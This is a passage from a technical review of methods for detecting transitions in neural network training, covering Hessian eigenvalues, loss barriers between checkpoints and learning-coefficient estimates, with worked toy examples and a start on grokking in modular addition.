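| 4,500 | 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 6,000 | 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 9,000 | 3.0 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

Someone tracking the top eigenvector would see nothing for 3,000 steps and then a rapid transition. The corner in the curve gets sharper as the matrix grows, so the result would also pass the physicists' test for a phase transition, which compares systems of increasing size. The eigenvalues do go through a real phase transition, but the signal that drives it grows at a constant rate.

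A researcher who knew v could avoid the threshold by computing vᵀMv, where M is the whole matrix. This number equals k plus a little noise, so it rises steadily from the start. In practice, the researcher could take v from a later checkpoint, as long as they then test it on a new run.

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, show that this kind of separation happens during training. Their simplest case is a one-layer linear network that learns to reproduce a fixed matrix W* containing a single pattern. If it starts from random weights W₀ and trains on unlimited data, its weights after t steps are

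W = qW₀ + (1 − q)W*, where q = (1 − η)^t.

The random part of the weights fades and the pattern grows, both smoothly. But the top eigenvalue of WWᵀ (a matrix computed from the weights, not the Hessian) separates from the bulk only when q falls below 1/(1 + r^(1/4)σ), where r is the ratio of rows to columns and σ is the scale of the starting weights. With r = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, this happens at about step 61 if σ = 1 and about step 147 if σ = 4.

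By the same formula, the loss averaged over all inputs is proportional to q², so it falls by about 2% at every step, including step 61. By then it has fallen by about 70% in total. In this model, the separation is better described as the point where a steadily growing pattern becomes visible in the eigenvalues, whereas Park, Bocchi and colleagues regard it as the point where informative representations emerge.

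Their simulations show similar separations in networks with nonlinear layers, and they found related behaviour in a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs. Nobody knows the right pattern for this task in advance, so they compared the main input directions of the first layer across runs with different random starts. When training went well, the directions agreed far more than expected by chance. This check helps separate learned structure from an accident of one run. But the agreement has the same threshold as the eigenvalue, so it isn't a better guide to when learning began.

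### Many measures change together early in training

Several of these measures change at once early in the training of large image classifiers. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. They tracked the neural tangent kernel, a table that records, for each pair of examples, how much a small gradient step on one changes the network's output on the other. The kernel changed quickly at first, then at a slow, constant rate.

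Over the same two to three epochs, the loss barrier between copies trained separately from one checkpoint fell to nearly zero. The pattern remained with a constant learning rate, so a drop in the learning rate can't explain it.

They also tested whether the early kernel was useful. They trained a network normally up to a certain epoch, froze its kernel, and continued training as if the outputs depended linearly on the weights. With a kernel from epoch 3 or 4, the final error was at most a third of the error with the untrained network's kernel, so the network had learned useful features very early. But much of the learning came after the supposed transition, since the kernel kept improving and matched full training only when it came from somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 of 200.

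Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar early period with a different test. They trained two identical networks on the same data in the same order, but shifted the weights of one by about 10⁻⁷ at different points in training. In VGG-16, an image classifier, a shift before about iteration 2,500 led to networks that disagreed on many test images and had a high loss barrier between them. A later shift had far less effect. They also used cosine similarity to compare the direction of the whole weight vector across checkpoints, and found that it changed markedly around iteration 2,500. In another classifier, ResNet-20, the change came between about iterations 100 and 500.

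These results are good evidence that early training differs from later training. The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them have to change together. Linearized training matches full training exactly if the kernel is constant, so the gap between them should shrink as the kernel changes more slowly. The change is also mostly a slowdown from a fast start to a steady pace, rather than a burst of rapid change partway through an otherwise slow run.

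Neither study identifies a mechanism. The kernel and the weight vector both describe the whole network, and neither study ablated any part to test what the network relied on before and after the change. The networks may have replaced crude features with better ones, or they may just have settled after a noisy start. Training the same networks on randomly shuffled labels would help separate these possibilities. If the early period looks the same when there is no rule to learn, it probably reflects how the optimizer settles rather than how the network comes to recognize images.

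## Loss barriers between checkpoints

Curvature describes the loss close to one set of weights. To compare two sets, researchers can mix them and measure the loss along the way. They average networks A and B weight by weight,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B,

and test the mixed network as α goes from 0 to 1. If the loss rises somewhere along this straight line, there is a loss barrier between the two networks. In 2020, Frankle, Dziugaite, Roy and Carbin called two trained networks linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. (A mode is a set of weights with low loss.)

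### Measuring a barrier when the losses differ

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) defines the loss barrier in the usual way, as the highest loss on the line between two checkpoints minus the average of the two checkpoints' losses. This definition works when those two losses are about equal, but they rarely are across a transition. If the loss is 2.0 before the jump and 0.2 after it, the average is 1.1, so the formula gives a barrier of 0.9 even if the loss falls steadily along the whole line.

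Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, measure the barrier above the line joining the two losses instead:

barrier = the maximum over α of L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B).

The table compares these definitions with two others for some invented losses at five evenly spaced points.

| Loss from A to B | Above the average of the ends | Above the line joining the ends | Above the higher end | Largest rise on the way |
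|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.55, 1.1, 0.65, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0, 1.95, 1.9, 1.5, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 1.2, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2.0, 2.6, 3.0, 1.8, 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Paul and colleagues' formula is correct for the first row, but in the second row it gives a large barrier even though the loss never rises. In the two-weight network described earlier, for example, weights that start equal and close to zero move along a straight line to (1, 1) during training, and the loss a fraction t of the way along is (1 − t²)²/2. This loss falls throughout, yet about 27% of the way along it is 0.065 above a straight line drawn between the starting and final losses. A slow start is enough to produce a "barrier" of this kind, and transitions are known for starting slowly.

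It therefore makes sense to report the largest rise as well. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) similarly counts a barrier wherever the loss increases along the line.

### Why the path has to be straight

Training follows a path between any two checkpoints from the same run, and the training loss usually falls along it, apart from some noise. So finding a curved path between them without a barrier adds almost no information.

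Curved low-loss paths are easy to find even between networks from separate runs. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, trained an image classifier in seven ways, varying settings such as the batch size, the optimizer and the size of the starting weights. They joined one network to each of the other six by a path with a single bend, and accuracy stayed high along every path. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, connected pairs of separately trained transformers that had learned modular addition. Loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85% along the curved paths.

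A straight line is more demanding because nobody has adjusted it to avoid high losses.

### Do barriers mark different mechanisms?

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) gives the main argument for using barriers to detect a change of mechanism. It defines a mechanism by the input features a network relies on. The paper tests for reliance on a feature, such as the background of a photograph, by changing that feature alone. If the loss does not rise, the network is invariant to the feature. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes.

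Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks with low loss on the same data must be mechanistically dissimilar if a loss barrier between them remains after allowing for rearrangements of the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. They show that this holds for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and otherwise rely on experiments.

In one experiment, researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, at a position that depended on the correct label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on the plain photographs ignored it. They could connect the two types of network with a simple low-loss curve but not with a low-loss straight line, even after reordering the neurons.

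They also trained networks on images with boxes and then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, there was usually no barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks, and both relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network no longer relied on the box. This fits the conjecture, but a large learning rate probably also moves the weights further, which could produce a barrier by itself.

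Lubana and colleagues then tried to create a barrier by adding a term to the fine-tuning loss that pushed the loss on the line between the two networks up to about 1. A second term made the network's average internal representation of each class similar with and without boxes. In the comparison below, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without them. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three seeds.

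| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | Fine-tuning with both new terms |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Box in the correct position, photograph replaced | 83.4 | 8.75 |

The ordinary network mostly followed the box even when the photograph contradicted it. The other network ignored the box, and in the last row it scored about as well as guessing. These results support the conjecture only moderately, because the second term directly trained that network to ignore the box. Lubana and colleagues report that both terms were needed for the full effect.

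They also cite a 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues that found a similar pattern in text classifiers. Models separated by barriers generalized differently and relied on different features of the text. For example, a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another could count shared words or take word order into account. The two strategies often give the same answer, but only the second distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". This result makes it less likely that the link between barriers and strategies is limited to images with artificial boxes.

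The conjecture is hard to apply to a transition for two reasons. First, it applies to pairs of networks that both have low loss, but the network is still bad at the task before most transitions. Grokking is a partial exception, because the network fits its training examples both before and after it generalizes. Second, the definition of similarity concerns which inputs a network uses, not how it computes with them. The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition both depend on the same two numbers, so this definition would not distinguish them.

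### Barriers between identical functions

A barrier can also separate two networks that compute the same function. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give zero loss when the target is x. Halfway between them, the weights are (1.25, 1.25) and the output is 1.5625x. If the loss is half the squared error, then at x = 1 it is (1.5625 − 1)²/2, or about 0.158.

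With weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), the output at the midpoint is about 25.5x and the loss is about 300, compared with 0.5 for a network that always outputs zero. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that barriers of this kind can be arbitrarily high in a broad class of networks. It also proves that if the weights are bounded, so is the barrier that rescaling can create.

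Rescaling each network so that a and b have the same size removes this barrier, because both pairs of weights become (1, 1). Other barriers between equivalent networks can remain. The weights (−1, −1) also compute the function perfectly, but halfway between them and (1, 1) both weights are zero, so the loss is 0.5.

Larger networks have many more equivalent versions. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. Ainsworth and colleagues calculate that a network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings. They reorder one network's neurons to match another's as closely as possible, comparing either the neurons' activations or their weights. Finding the best order is computationally intractable for deep networks, so they use approximate methods.

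This matching removed the barrier between separately trained ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, but left one on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out in *BUMP* that the success on CIFAR-10 required networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. When they tested ResNet-20 at the standard width and at twice that width, large barriers remained after matching. A barrier that remains after matching could therefore mean that the networks differ in mechanism, that the approximate search missed a good arrangement, or that the networks are too narrow.

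Reordering and rescaling neurons is also not enough to align two transformers. Multiplying an attention head's queries by an invertible matrix, and its keys by the corresponding inverse, leaves its attention scores unchanged. According to Kiss and colleagues, the first demonstration of linear mode connectivity between transformers, in 2025, had to allow for a wider class of symmetries than permutations.

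Checkpoints from one run should need less matching than separately trained networks because they share an initialization. But components can still trade roles during training. In the 160M Pythia model, one attention head stopped copying names while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A straight line between checkpoints from before and after that change might cross a loss barrier, and swapping the heads back might lower it.

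### A new mechanism without a barrier

The mechanism can change between two checkpoints even when there is no barrier between them. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data the two inputs and the correct output are always equal. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the data perfectly, and so does every weighted average of the two, so there is no barrier even though one network relies only on x₁ and the other only on x₂. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models. In a simplified setting, they find that a straight low-loss path between different mechanisms can exist only if the mechanisms are similarly complex.

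The verb example from earlier is another case. If the strength of each of the two competing mechanisms is a single weight, and both weights change steadily, training follows a straight line and the loss never rises along it, even though the mechanism behind the answer changes.

The size of the barrier also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Two checkpoints a few steps apart will have almost no barrier between them, whatever is happening in the network, so a researcher could divide any transition into intervals so short that none of them contains a barrier.

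### Barriers along ordinary training runs

Barriers are common in training runs with no reported transition. In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) measured the test loss of image classifiers along straight lines from checkpoints to the final weights of the same run.

| Network | Steps in the run | Barriers begin at about step | No barrier after about step |
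|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 62,560 | 16 | 8,000 |
| ResNet-20 | 62,560 | 16 | 2,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 112,590 | 256 | 50,000 |

For ResNet-50, a barrier separated the current weights from the final ones for over 40% of the run. A barrier between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of a special event unless it is larger than the barriers elsewhere in the run. A simple network trained on handwritten digits showed no barriers.

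The learning-rate schedule can also create barriers. Gotmare and colleagues trained VGG-16 with warm restarts, in which the learning rate falls smoothly, then jumps back up. They found barriers on the straight lines connecting the epoch 30 and epoch 70 checkpoints to the epoch 150 checkpoint. In an ordinary run, where the learning rate only decreased, the loss fell almost linearly along each of the three lines they tested.

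When Gotmare and colleagues mapped the loss around epochs 70 and 150, neither checkpoint was strictly a minimum, and the two did not appear to lie in separate basins. Each restart therefore does not seem to have moved the network from one minimum to another. A barrier on the straight line between two checkpoints shows only that the loss rises along that line, not that every path between them has a barrier.

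### Forked runs

Researchers can also measure barriers between forked runs, which are copies of one checkpoint trained on differently ordered data. If the barrier between the finished networks is close to zero, training before the fork had already determined which linearly connected region the copies would reach. Standard image classifiers reach this point early, within the first few epochs in the experiments by Fort and colleagues described above.

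The answer also depends on the examples used to measure the loss. Paul and colleagues ranked training images by the size of the network's errors on them early in training. On the 1,000 easiest images, the barrier between forked networks vanished when the fork came very early, but on the 1,000 hardest it persisted for much later forks. Someone studying one ability should therefore measure the barrier on examples that require that ability, since an average over all the data could hide it.

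Even when no loss barrier separates two networks, training may not move freely between them. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) found that curvature rises along low-loss paths between separately trained image classifiers. A valley with loss g(y)x²/2 shows why this matters. Here y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from its floor, and g(y) is the curvature across it. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, but noise in training keeps pushing the weights off it, where the slope along the valley is g′(y)x²/2. Gradient descent then moves the weights towards smaller g, where the valley is wider.

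Di Carlo and colleagues tested this by starting networks partway along such a path and training them while repeatedly projecting them back onto it. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even though the loss there was slightly higher. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise drives the movement. In forked runs, some forks were late enough to remove the loss barrier between the finished networks but not the bump in curvature. Two forks with no loss barrier between them may therefore still be separated in practice.

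### The closest test of a transition

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, come closest to testing for barriers at a reported transition. They used three small tasks on which networks grok: deciding whether two numbers have the same parity, finding the parity of three bits hidden among 50, and modular addition. From 70 runs, they created 239,260 branches. For each branch, they restarted training from a saved state on the plateau before generalization, raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, and then continued as before.

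Lin and Wang compared each branch with its original run at the point where each first reached 95% accuracy on unseen examples. Matching the accuracies avoids most of the problem of unequal losses, and they also measured the barrier above the line joining the two losses.

Early changes to weight decay often left a loss barrier between the resulting network and the original. For later changes, the barrier fell towards zero while accuracy on unseen examples was still at chance. The network still generalized earlier if weight decay was increased at these later points, and later if it was decreased. In the first task, the barriers dropped at about the time this orderly response appeared, but in modular addition they were already low well before it.

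This is good evidence that something about the eventual solution is settled during the plateau, before accuracy improves. Later branches had less time to diverge, which could explain part of the fall in the barriers. Lin and Wang argue that this isn't the main cause, because branches starting only 500 epochs apart behaved differently over several thousand epochs. For the first two tasks, they also selected unusual runs, with a long plateau and a sharp rise. In the first task, only 105 of 1,000 runs qualified, and they used 30 of those.

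Their experiment compares two networks that have both generalized, so it does not show whether a loss barrier separates a network before the jump from the same network after it. No published study seems to measure this directly.

The experiment would take fairly little compute on a small network that groks. Researchers would save frequent checkpoints at a constant learning rate, then draw a straight line between the weights just before the jump and those just after it. For comparison, they would draw lines of the same length between pairs of checkpoints that are both before the jump or both after it. Along each line, they would measure the loss on training examples and on unseen ones, and report its largest rise and its height above a straight line joining the losses at the two ends. They would repeat this with several seeds, and again after matching the networks' neurons and scales.

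If a loss barrier appeared only between checkpoints on opposite sides of the jump, distance alone could not explain it. Ablating the suspected old and new mechanisms in both checkpoints, and in the interpolated networks between them, would then help show whether a change of mechanism caused the barrier. In grokking, training loss would be especially informative because it is low at both checkpoints. A rise between them would mean that interpolation had broken a task each network could do alone.

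## Estimates of the learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient describes the volume of weights around a given set that have almost the same loss, and how quickly that volume shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. It describes the surroundings of one set of weights, whereas a loss barrier describes the route between two.

### Measuring the room around a minimum

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient for weights w* at a local minimum of the loss. Take a small ball around w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in it whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

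V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, which is 1 in the examples below, so that the logarithm drops out. The exponent λ is the coefficient.

For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is below ε when w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. If the weight has no effect on the loss, the interval does not shrink as ε does, and λ is 0.

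| Permitted excess loss ε | Length for w² | Length for w⁴ | Length for an unused weight between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 | 2 |

When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate weights, their coefficients add. A quadratic bowl in d dimensions therefore has a coefficient of d/2, and a lower coefficient means some weights are unused or only weakly constrained, so researchers often treat the coefficient as a measure of a network's complexity.

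At w = 0, the second derivative is 2 for w² but 0 for both w⁴ and the unused weight, so the Hessian's eigenvalues cannot distinguish the last two, although their learning coefficients differ. The coefficient does not measure how strong the curvature is. 100w² is a hundred times as sharp as w², but its exponent is still 1/2. In the two-weight network, the solutions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) differ greatly in sharpness, yet both have a coefficient of 1/2, because the loss at each is flat along the valley floor and curved across it. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the coefficient unchanged, so it avoids one of the main objections to sharpness as a measure.

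### Why a more complex solution can win suddenly

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It assigns a probability to every set and revises the probabilities as examples arrive. After n examples, the probability of a region of weights is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

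F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

L is the lowest loss in the region, λ is the learning coefficient there, and n is the number of examples. Because n grows faster than ln n, a simple region with a mediocre loss can be favored when there are few examples, but a more complex region with a lower loss is favored once there are enough.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated the learning coefficient for a very small network in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The network receives six numbers, all but one of them zero, compresses them into two, and tries to reconstruct all six. It represents each input as an arrow in the plane. In one solution, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six form a hexagon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a coefficient of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a coefficient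 of 8.5. The hexagon's coefficient is higher because it constrains three more weights, each of which adds 1/2.

| Examples n | F for the pentagon | F for the hexagon | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 | Pentagon, by about 130 to 1 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 | Hexagon, by about 27,000 to 1 |

Including the terms left out of the formula makes the hexagon less favored and moves the predicted switch to about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets at each size, the hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. The theory therefore predicts this switch well for a Bayesian learner. The switch is abrupt and changes the kind of solution, so it is close to what physicists call a "phase transition", with the amount of data as the control parameter.

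### Gradient training is not Bayesian sampling

Gradient training moves a single point through the weight space, usually with a fixed set of examples. Bayesian probability can shift from one region to another without crossing the space between them, but a network in training has to follow a path through that space. Chen and colleagues trained their networks on 1,000 examples, where the full formula favours the hexagon by more than 1,000 to 1, but never saw a network go from the pentagon to the hexagon.

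They therefore propose a weaker claim, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training moves between two regions, a Bayesian learner would also switch between them at some number of examples. Their analysis supports this for all the transitions they observed except two, for which it was inconclusive. Nobody has yet derived the behaviour of gradient training from the free energy.

The training runs look encouraging. Chen and colleagues started one set near a four-cornered solution, so that the networks would pass through several plateaus, and another set of 400 from weights sampled at n = 100. The loss levelled off at values that matched the known solutions. As it dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated learning coefficient rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

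In one of these steps, some networks that had reached the pentagon learned to output the ignored input's average value, a constant 1/12. This is about the least a network can learn about an input, yet it raises the theoretical coefficient from 7 to 8.5, as much as adding the sixth arrow would. The size of a step in the coefficient is therefore a poor guide to how much the mechanism changed.

### How the estimate works

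Nobody can compute the coefficient of a large network exactly. The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced takes four steps.

1. Start at a checkpoint w*.
2. Take many small, noisy steps from there. Each combines the slope of the loss on a random batch, a pull back towards w*, and random noise.
3. Average the loss over the weights visited, and subtract the loss at w*.
4. Multiply the difference by a constant K, which in the original version is n/ln n.

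The steps are meant to visit each set of weights w in proportion to

exp(−K·L(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²),

where γ is the strength of the pull. If the pull is weak, the average excess loss is 1/(2K) for w² and 1/(4K) for w⁴, so multiplying by K gives back 1/2 and 1/4. Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where a formula gives the true coefficient, and the estimates were accurate. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, there is no known value to compare with, and they recommend relying only on differences between similar networks.

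The pull causes trouble, though. In a direction with curvature h, where the loss is hx²/2, the samples have a variance of 1/(Kh + γ), and the estimate comes to

½ · h / (h + γ/K)

instead of the correct 1/2. Directions with a curvature well above γ/K count in full and flatter ones hardly count. The true coefficient ignores curvature, but the estimate doesn't. This matters because the learning rate limits curvature, so changing it could shift the estimate while the mechanism stays the same. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate for ResNet-18. They take this as a preference for simpler networks, which may be right, but some of the effect could come from the pull. Removing the pull isn't an option, since the sampler would wander off to other solutions. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that anyone who looks at a local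 coefficient has to choose the size of the neighbourhood.

The other weakness is that the definition requires a local minimum, and checkpoints in the middle of training usually aren't at one. In the two-weight network, for example, both weights are near zero on the plateau, where the loss curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, with curvatures of 1 and −1. With K = 1,000 and γ = 2,000, the formula gives 1/6 for the first and −1/2 for the second, a total of −1/3. After the jump the curvatures are 2 and 0, and the total is 1/4. Halfway through the jump, the slope carries the samples downhill and the estimate falls to about −80. An experimenter would see the estimate drop sharply and then settle at a higher level than before, even though the network uses the same mechanism throughout.

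Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at some plateaus, though they report that the order of the solutions was still right. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), by contrast, obtained stable values throughout training in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, once the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough. They call the reason an open problem and suggest that the method may be measuring the coefficient of some other function, for which the checkpoint is a stationary point. They also warn that sampler settings chosen at the end of training can fail earlier in the run, where the estimates may blow up, fail to settle, or drop as the sampler moves to a better solution.

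### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator to checkpoints of two networks. One was a language model with two layers of attention and about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and a regression task. It read pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. They smoothed each curve of estimates, marked where it levelled off, and called the stretches between these points stages. Then they looked for changes in the networks.

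| Network | Steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | It learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| | 900–6,500 | It starts to use word position and learns common short phrases |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token strengthen; the estimate falls |
| | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| | After 17,000 | No significant change |
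| Regression | 0–1,000 | It learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| | 1,000–40,000 | It learns to use the examples |
| | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | It gets worse on unusually large inputs; the estimate falls |
| | After 320,000 | No significant change |

A stage boundary in this scheme is a pause rather than a jump, and a stage can be long. The second regression stage took 39,000 steps. Finding a stage is therefore not evidence of a rapid change, and Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be even more gradual.

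The boundaries are also hard to see in the language model's loss. That isn't necessarily a defect, because an average loss can hide internal changes, such as the development of previous-token heads in the third stage. But the stages don't correspond neatly to mechanisms either. The induction circuit, for example, developed over three stages. Its heads began to connect in the second stage, before their attention patterns changed noticeably, and attention to the previous token kept rising through the third and fourth.

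The stages cover the entire run, so any change the researchers measured had to fall in one of them. Changes that start or stop at a boundary between stages are better evidence. For example, the language model's predictions came closest to simple two-token statistics around step 900, and removing the information about word position began to hurt performance at about the same time. The estimate also paused there, probably for a related reason.

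The number of boundaries depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time axis, and how flat the curve must be to count as level. At a peak or a trough, the slope is zero on any time axis. Where the curve slows down before rising again, the choice of axis matters. The slope on a logarithmic axis is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so the same slowdown looks ten times as steep there at step 10,000 as at step 1,000. Hoogland and colleagues reply that once these choices are fixed, the procedure runs without human judgment. They repeated it with five random seeds and found the first four language stages and all five regression stages every time, although the last language stage split in two more places in three of the runs. So the boundaries aren't just noise, but the interpretations in the table come from one run of each network.

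The falling estimates fit the theory less well. In the standard account, a transition lowers the loss and raises the coefficient. In the regression network, many weights in the final normalization step went to zero as the estimate fell, and Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this left other weights unused. A lower coefficient at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, so the fall doesn't contradict the formula. But if the coefficient can either rise or fall during a transition, the direction of the change is a weak test.

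A single coefficient for the whole network also combines the effects of all its weights and all types of data. Wang and colleagues (2024) developed refined versions that sample only some of the weights, such as those of one attention head, or measure the loss on only one type of data. For example, if the loss is w₁² + w₂⁴, the full coefficient is 3/4, but holding w₁ fixed and varying only w₂ gives 1/4. Wang and colleagues used these versions to follow attention heads in a transformer as they took on different roles. The refined versions come closer to supporting a claim about mechanisms because they identify a part of the network that an experimenter can then ablate.

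### A mouse, some cheese and 25 seeds

In the most recent study, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) turned to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. They proved a version of the free-energy formula in which regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, replaces the loss, and used it to predict that the estimated learning coefficient should rise when regret suddenly drops.

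Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated mouse that searches for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The network typically passed through three strategies. For each of 25 seeds, they estimated the learning coefficient at six checkpoints per strategy.

| Strategy | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
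|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The means differ clearly, but individual estimates are less reliable. For example, a value of 220 is about two standard deviations above the second mean and 1.3 below the third.

The estimate may just be another measure of regret. Elliott and colleagues argue against this by showing that, in the 23 runs with all three strategies, the average estimates and average regrets did not fall on a straight line (p ≈ 0.0001). This rules out a linear relationship but not a curved one. In a more relevant check, they recomputed the estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the last two strategies are equally good and so have the same regret. The switch between them was often still visible as a spike or a change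 of slope, so the estimate seems to contain information that regret does not, though these estimates were much noisier. The overall size of the weights doesn't explain the staircase either, since it grew steadily throughout.

During the last strategy, the estimate drifted down in every run, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think the network was finding a simpler way to represent the same strategy. They may well be right, but they inferred this from the estimate and did not examine the network's internals.

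The theory also gives a more precise prediction than a rise in the estimate, namely that the switch should come when n/ln n equals the difference in coefficients divided by the difference in regret. Elliott and colleagues predicted the time of the first switch to within about 9%, but they used a formula that doesn't include the coefficient. It was fitted to two training settings, the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and the discount on later rewards.

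### From a change in the estimate to a reorganization

The two-weight network shows that the estimate can step up without a new mechanism. The mechanism can also change while the estimate stays flat, so a flat estimate is weak evidence that the mechanism stayed the same. For example, the linear network from earlier, whose two inputs always equal the correct output, can rely entirely on either input. The coefficient is 1/2 in both cases because both solutions lie on the same line of perfect weights. In the toy model, the hexagon and the pentagon with the constant output both have a coefficient of 8.5.

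A change in the estimate is best treated as a reason to look inside the network, which is how its proponents mostly present it. Hoogland and colleagues point out that researchers must understand a mechanism before they can build a progress measure for it, whereas the estimate can reveal a change that nobody was looking for. In their regression network, the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the sum of the eigenvalues revealed only one of the four boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues call their results preliminary, don't claim to have found every important change, and say that the causal link between the coefficient and the network's structure still needs testing.

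Lee and colleagues found some interventional support for the wider theory. In a small linear network, leaving out an example did the most damage during the stage when its estimated influence peaked. But the experiment tested influence and did not test the learning coefficient.

The larger gap is that researchers already knew about induction heads when they matched them to a stage. Barez and colleagues note that the evidence is largely retrospective and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition. The reinforcement-learning study partly addresses this, since the theory specified the direction of the change in advance, but earlier experiments had already shown the same staircases. A stronger test would fix the sampler settings and the rule for placing stage boundaries on one set of runs, apply them to a new run while it trains, and record the boundaries before anyone measures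 the model's heads or abilities. Ablations before and after each boundary, and across stretches where the estimate stayed flat, could then show how often the mechanism changed in each case.

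## The tests applied to grokking

Researchers have run more of these tests on grokking than on any other transition, because the networks are small and the tasks follow an exact rule. In the most thorough study, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a grokked network had learned, then used it to measure the same network throughout training.

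### Addition with waves

They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs perfectly but generalized to the rest only after about 10,000 epochs. (Each epoch was a single step on the whole training set.)

The finished network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. Its attention and MLP layers then combine the values for a and b, using identities such as

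cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, each candidate answer c gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over a few frequencies.

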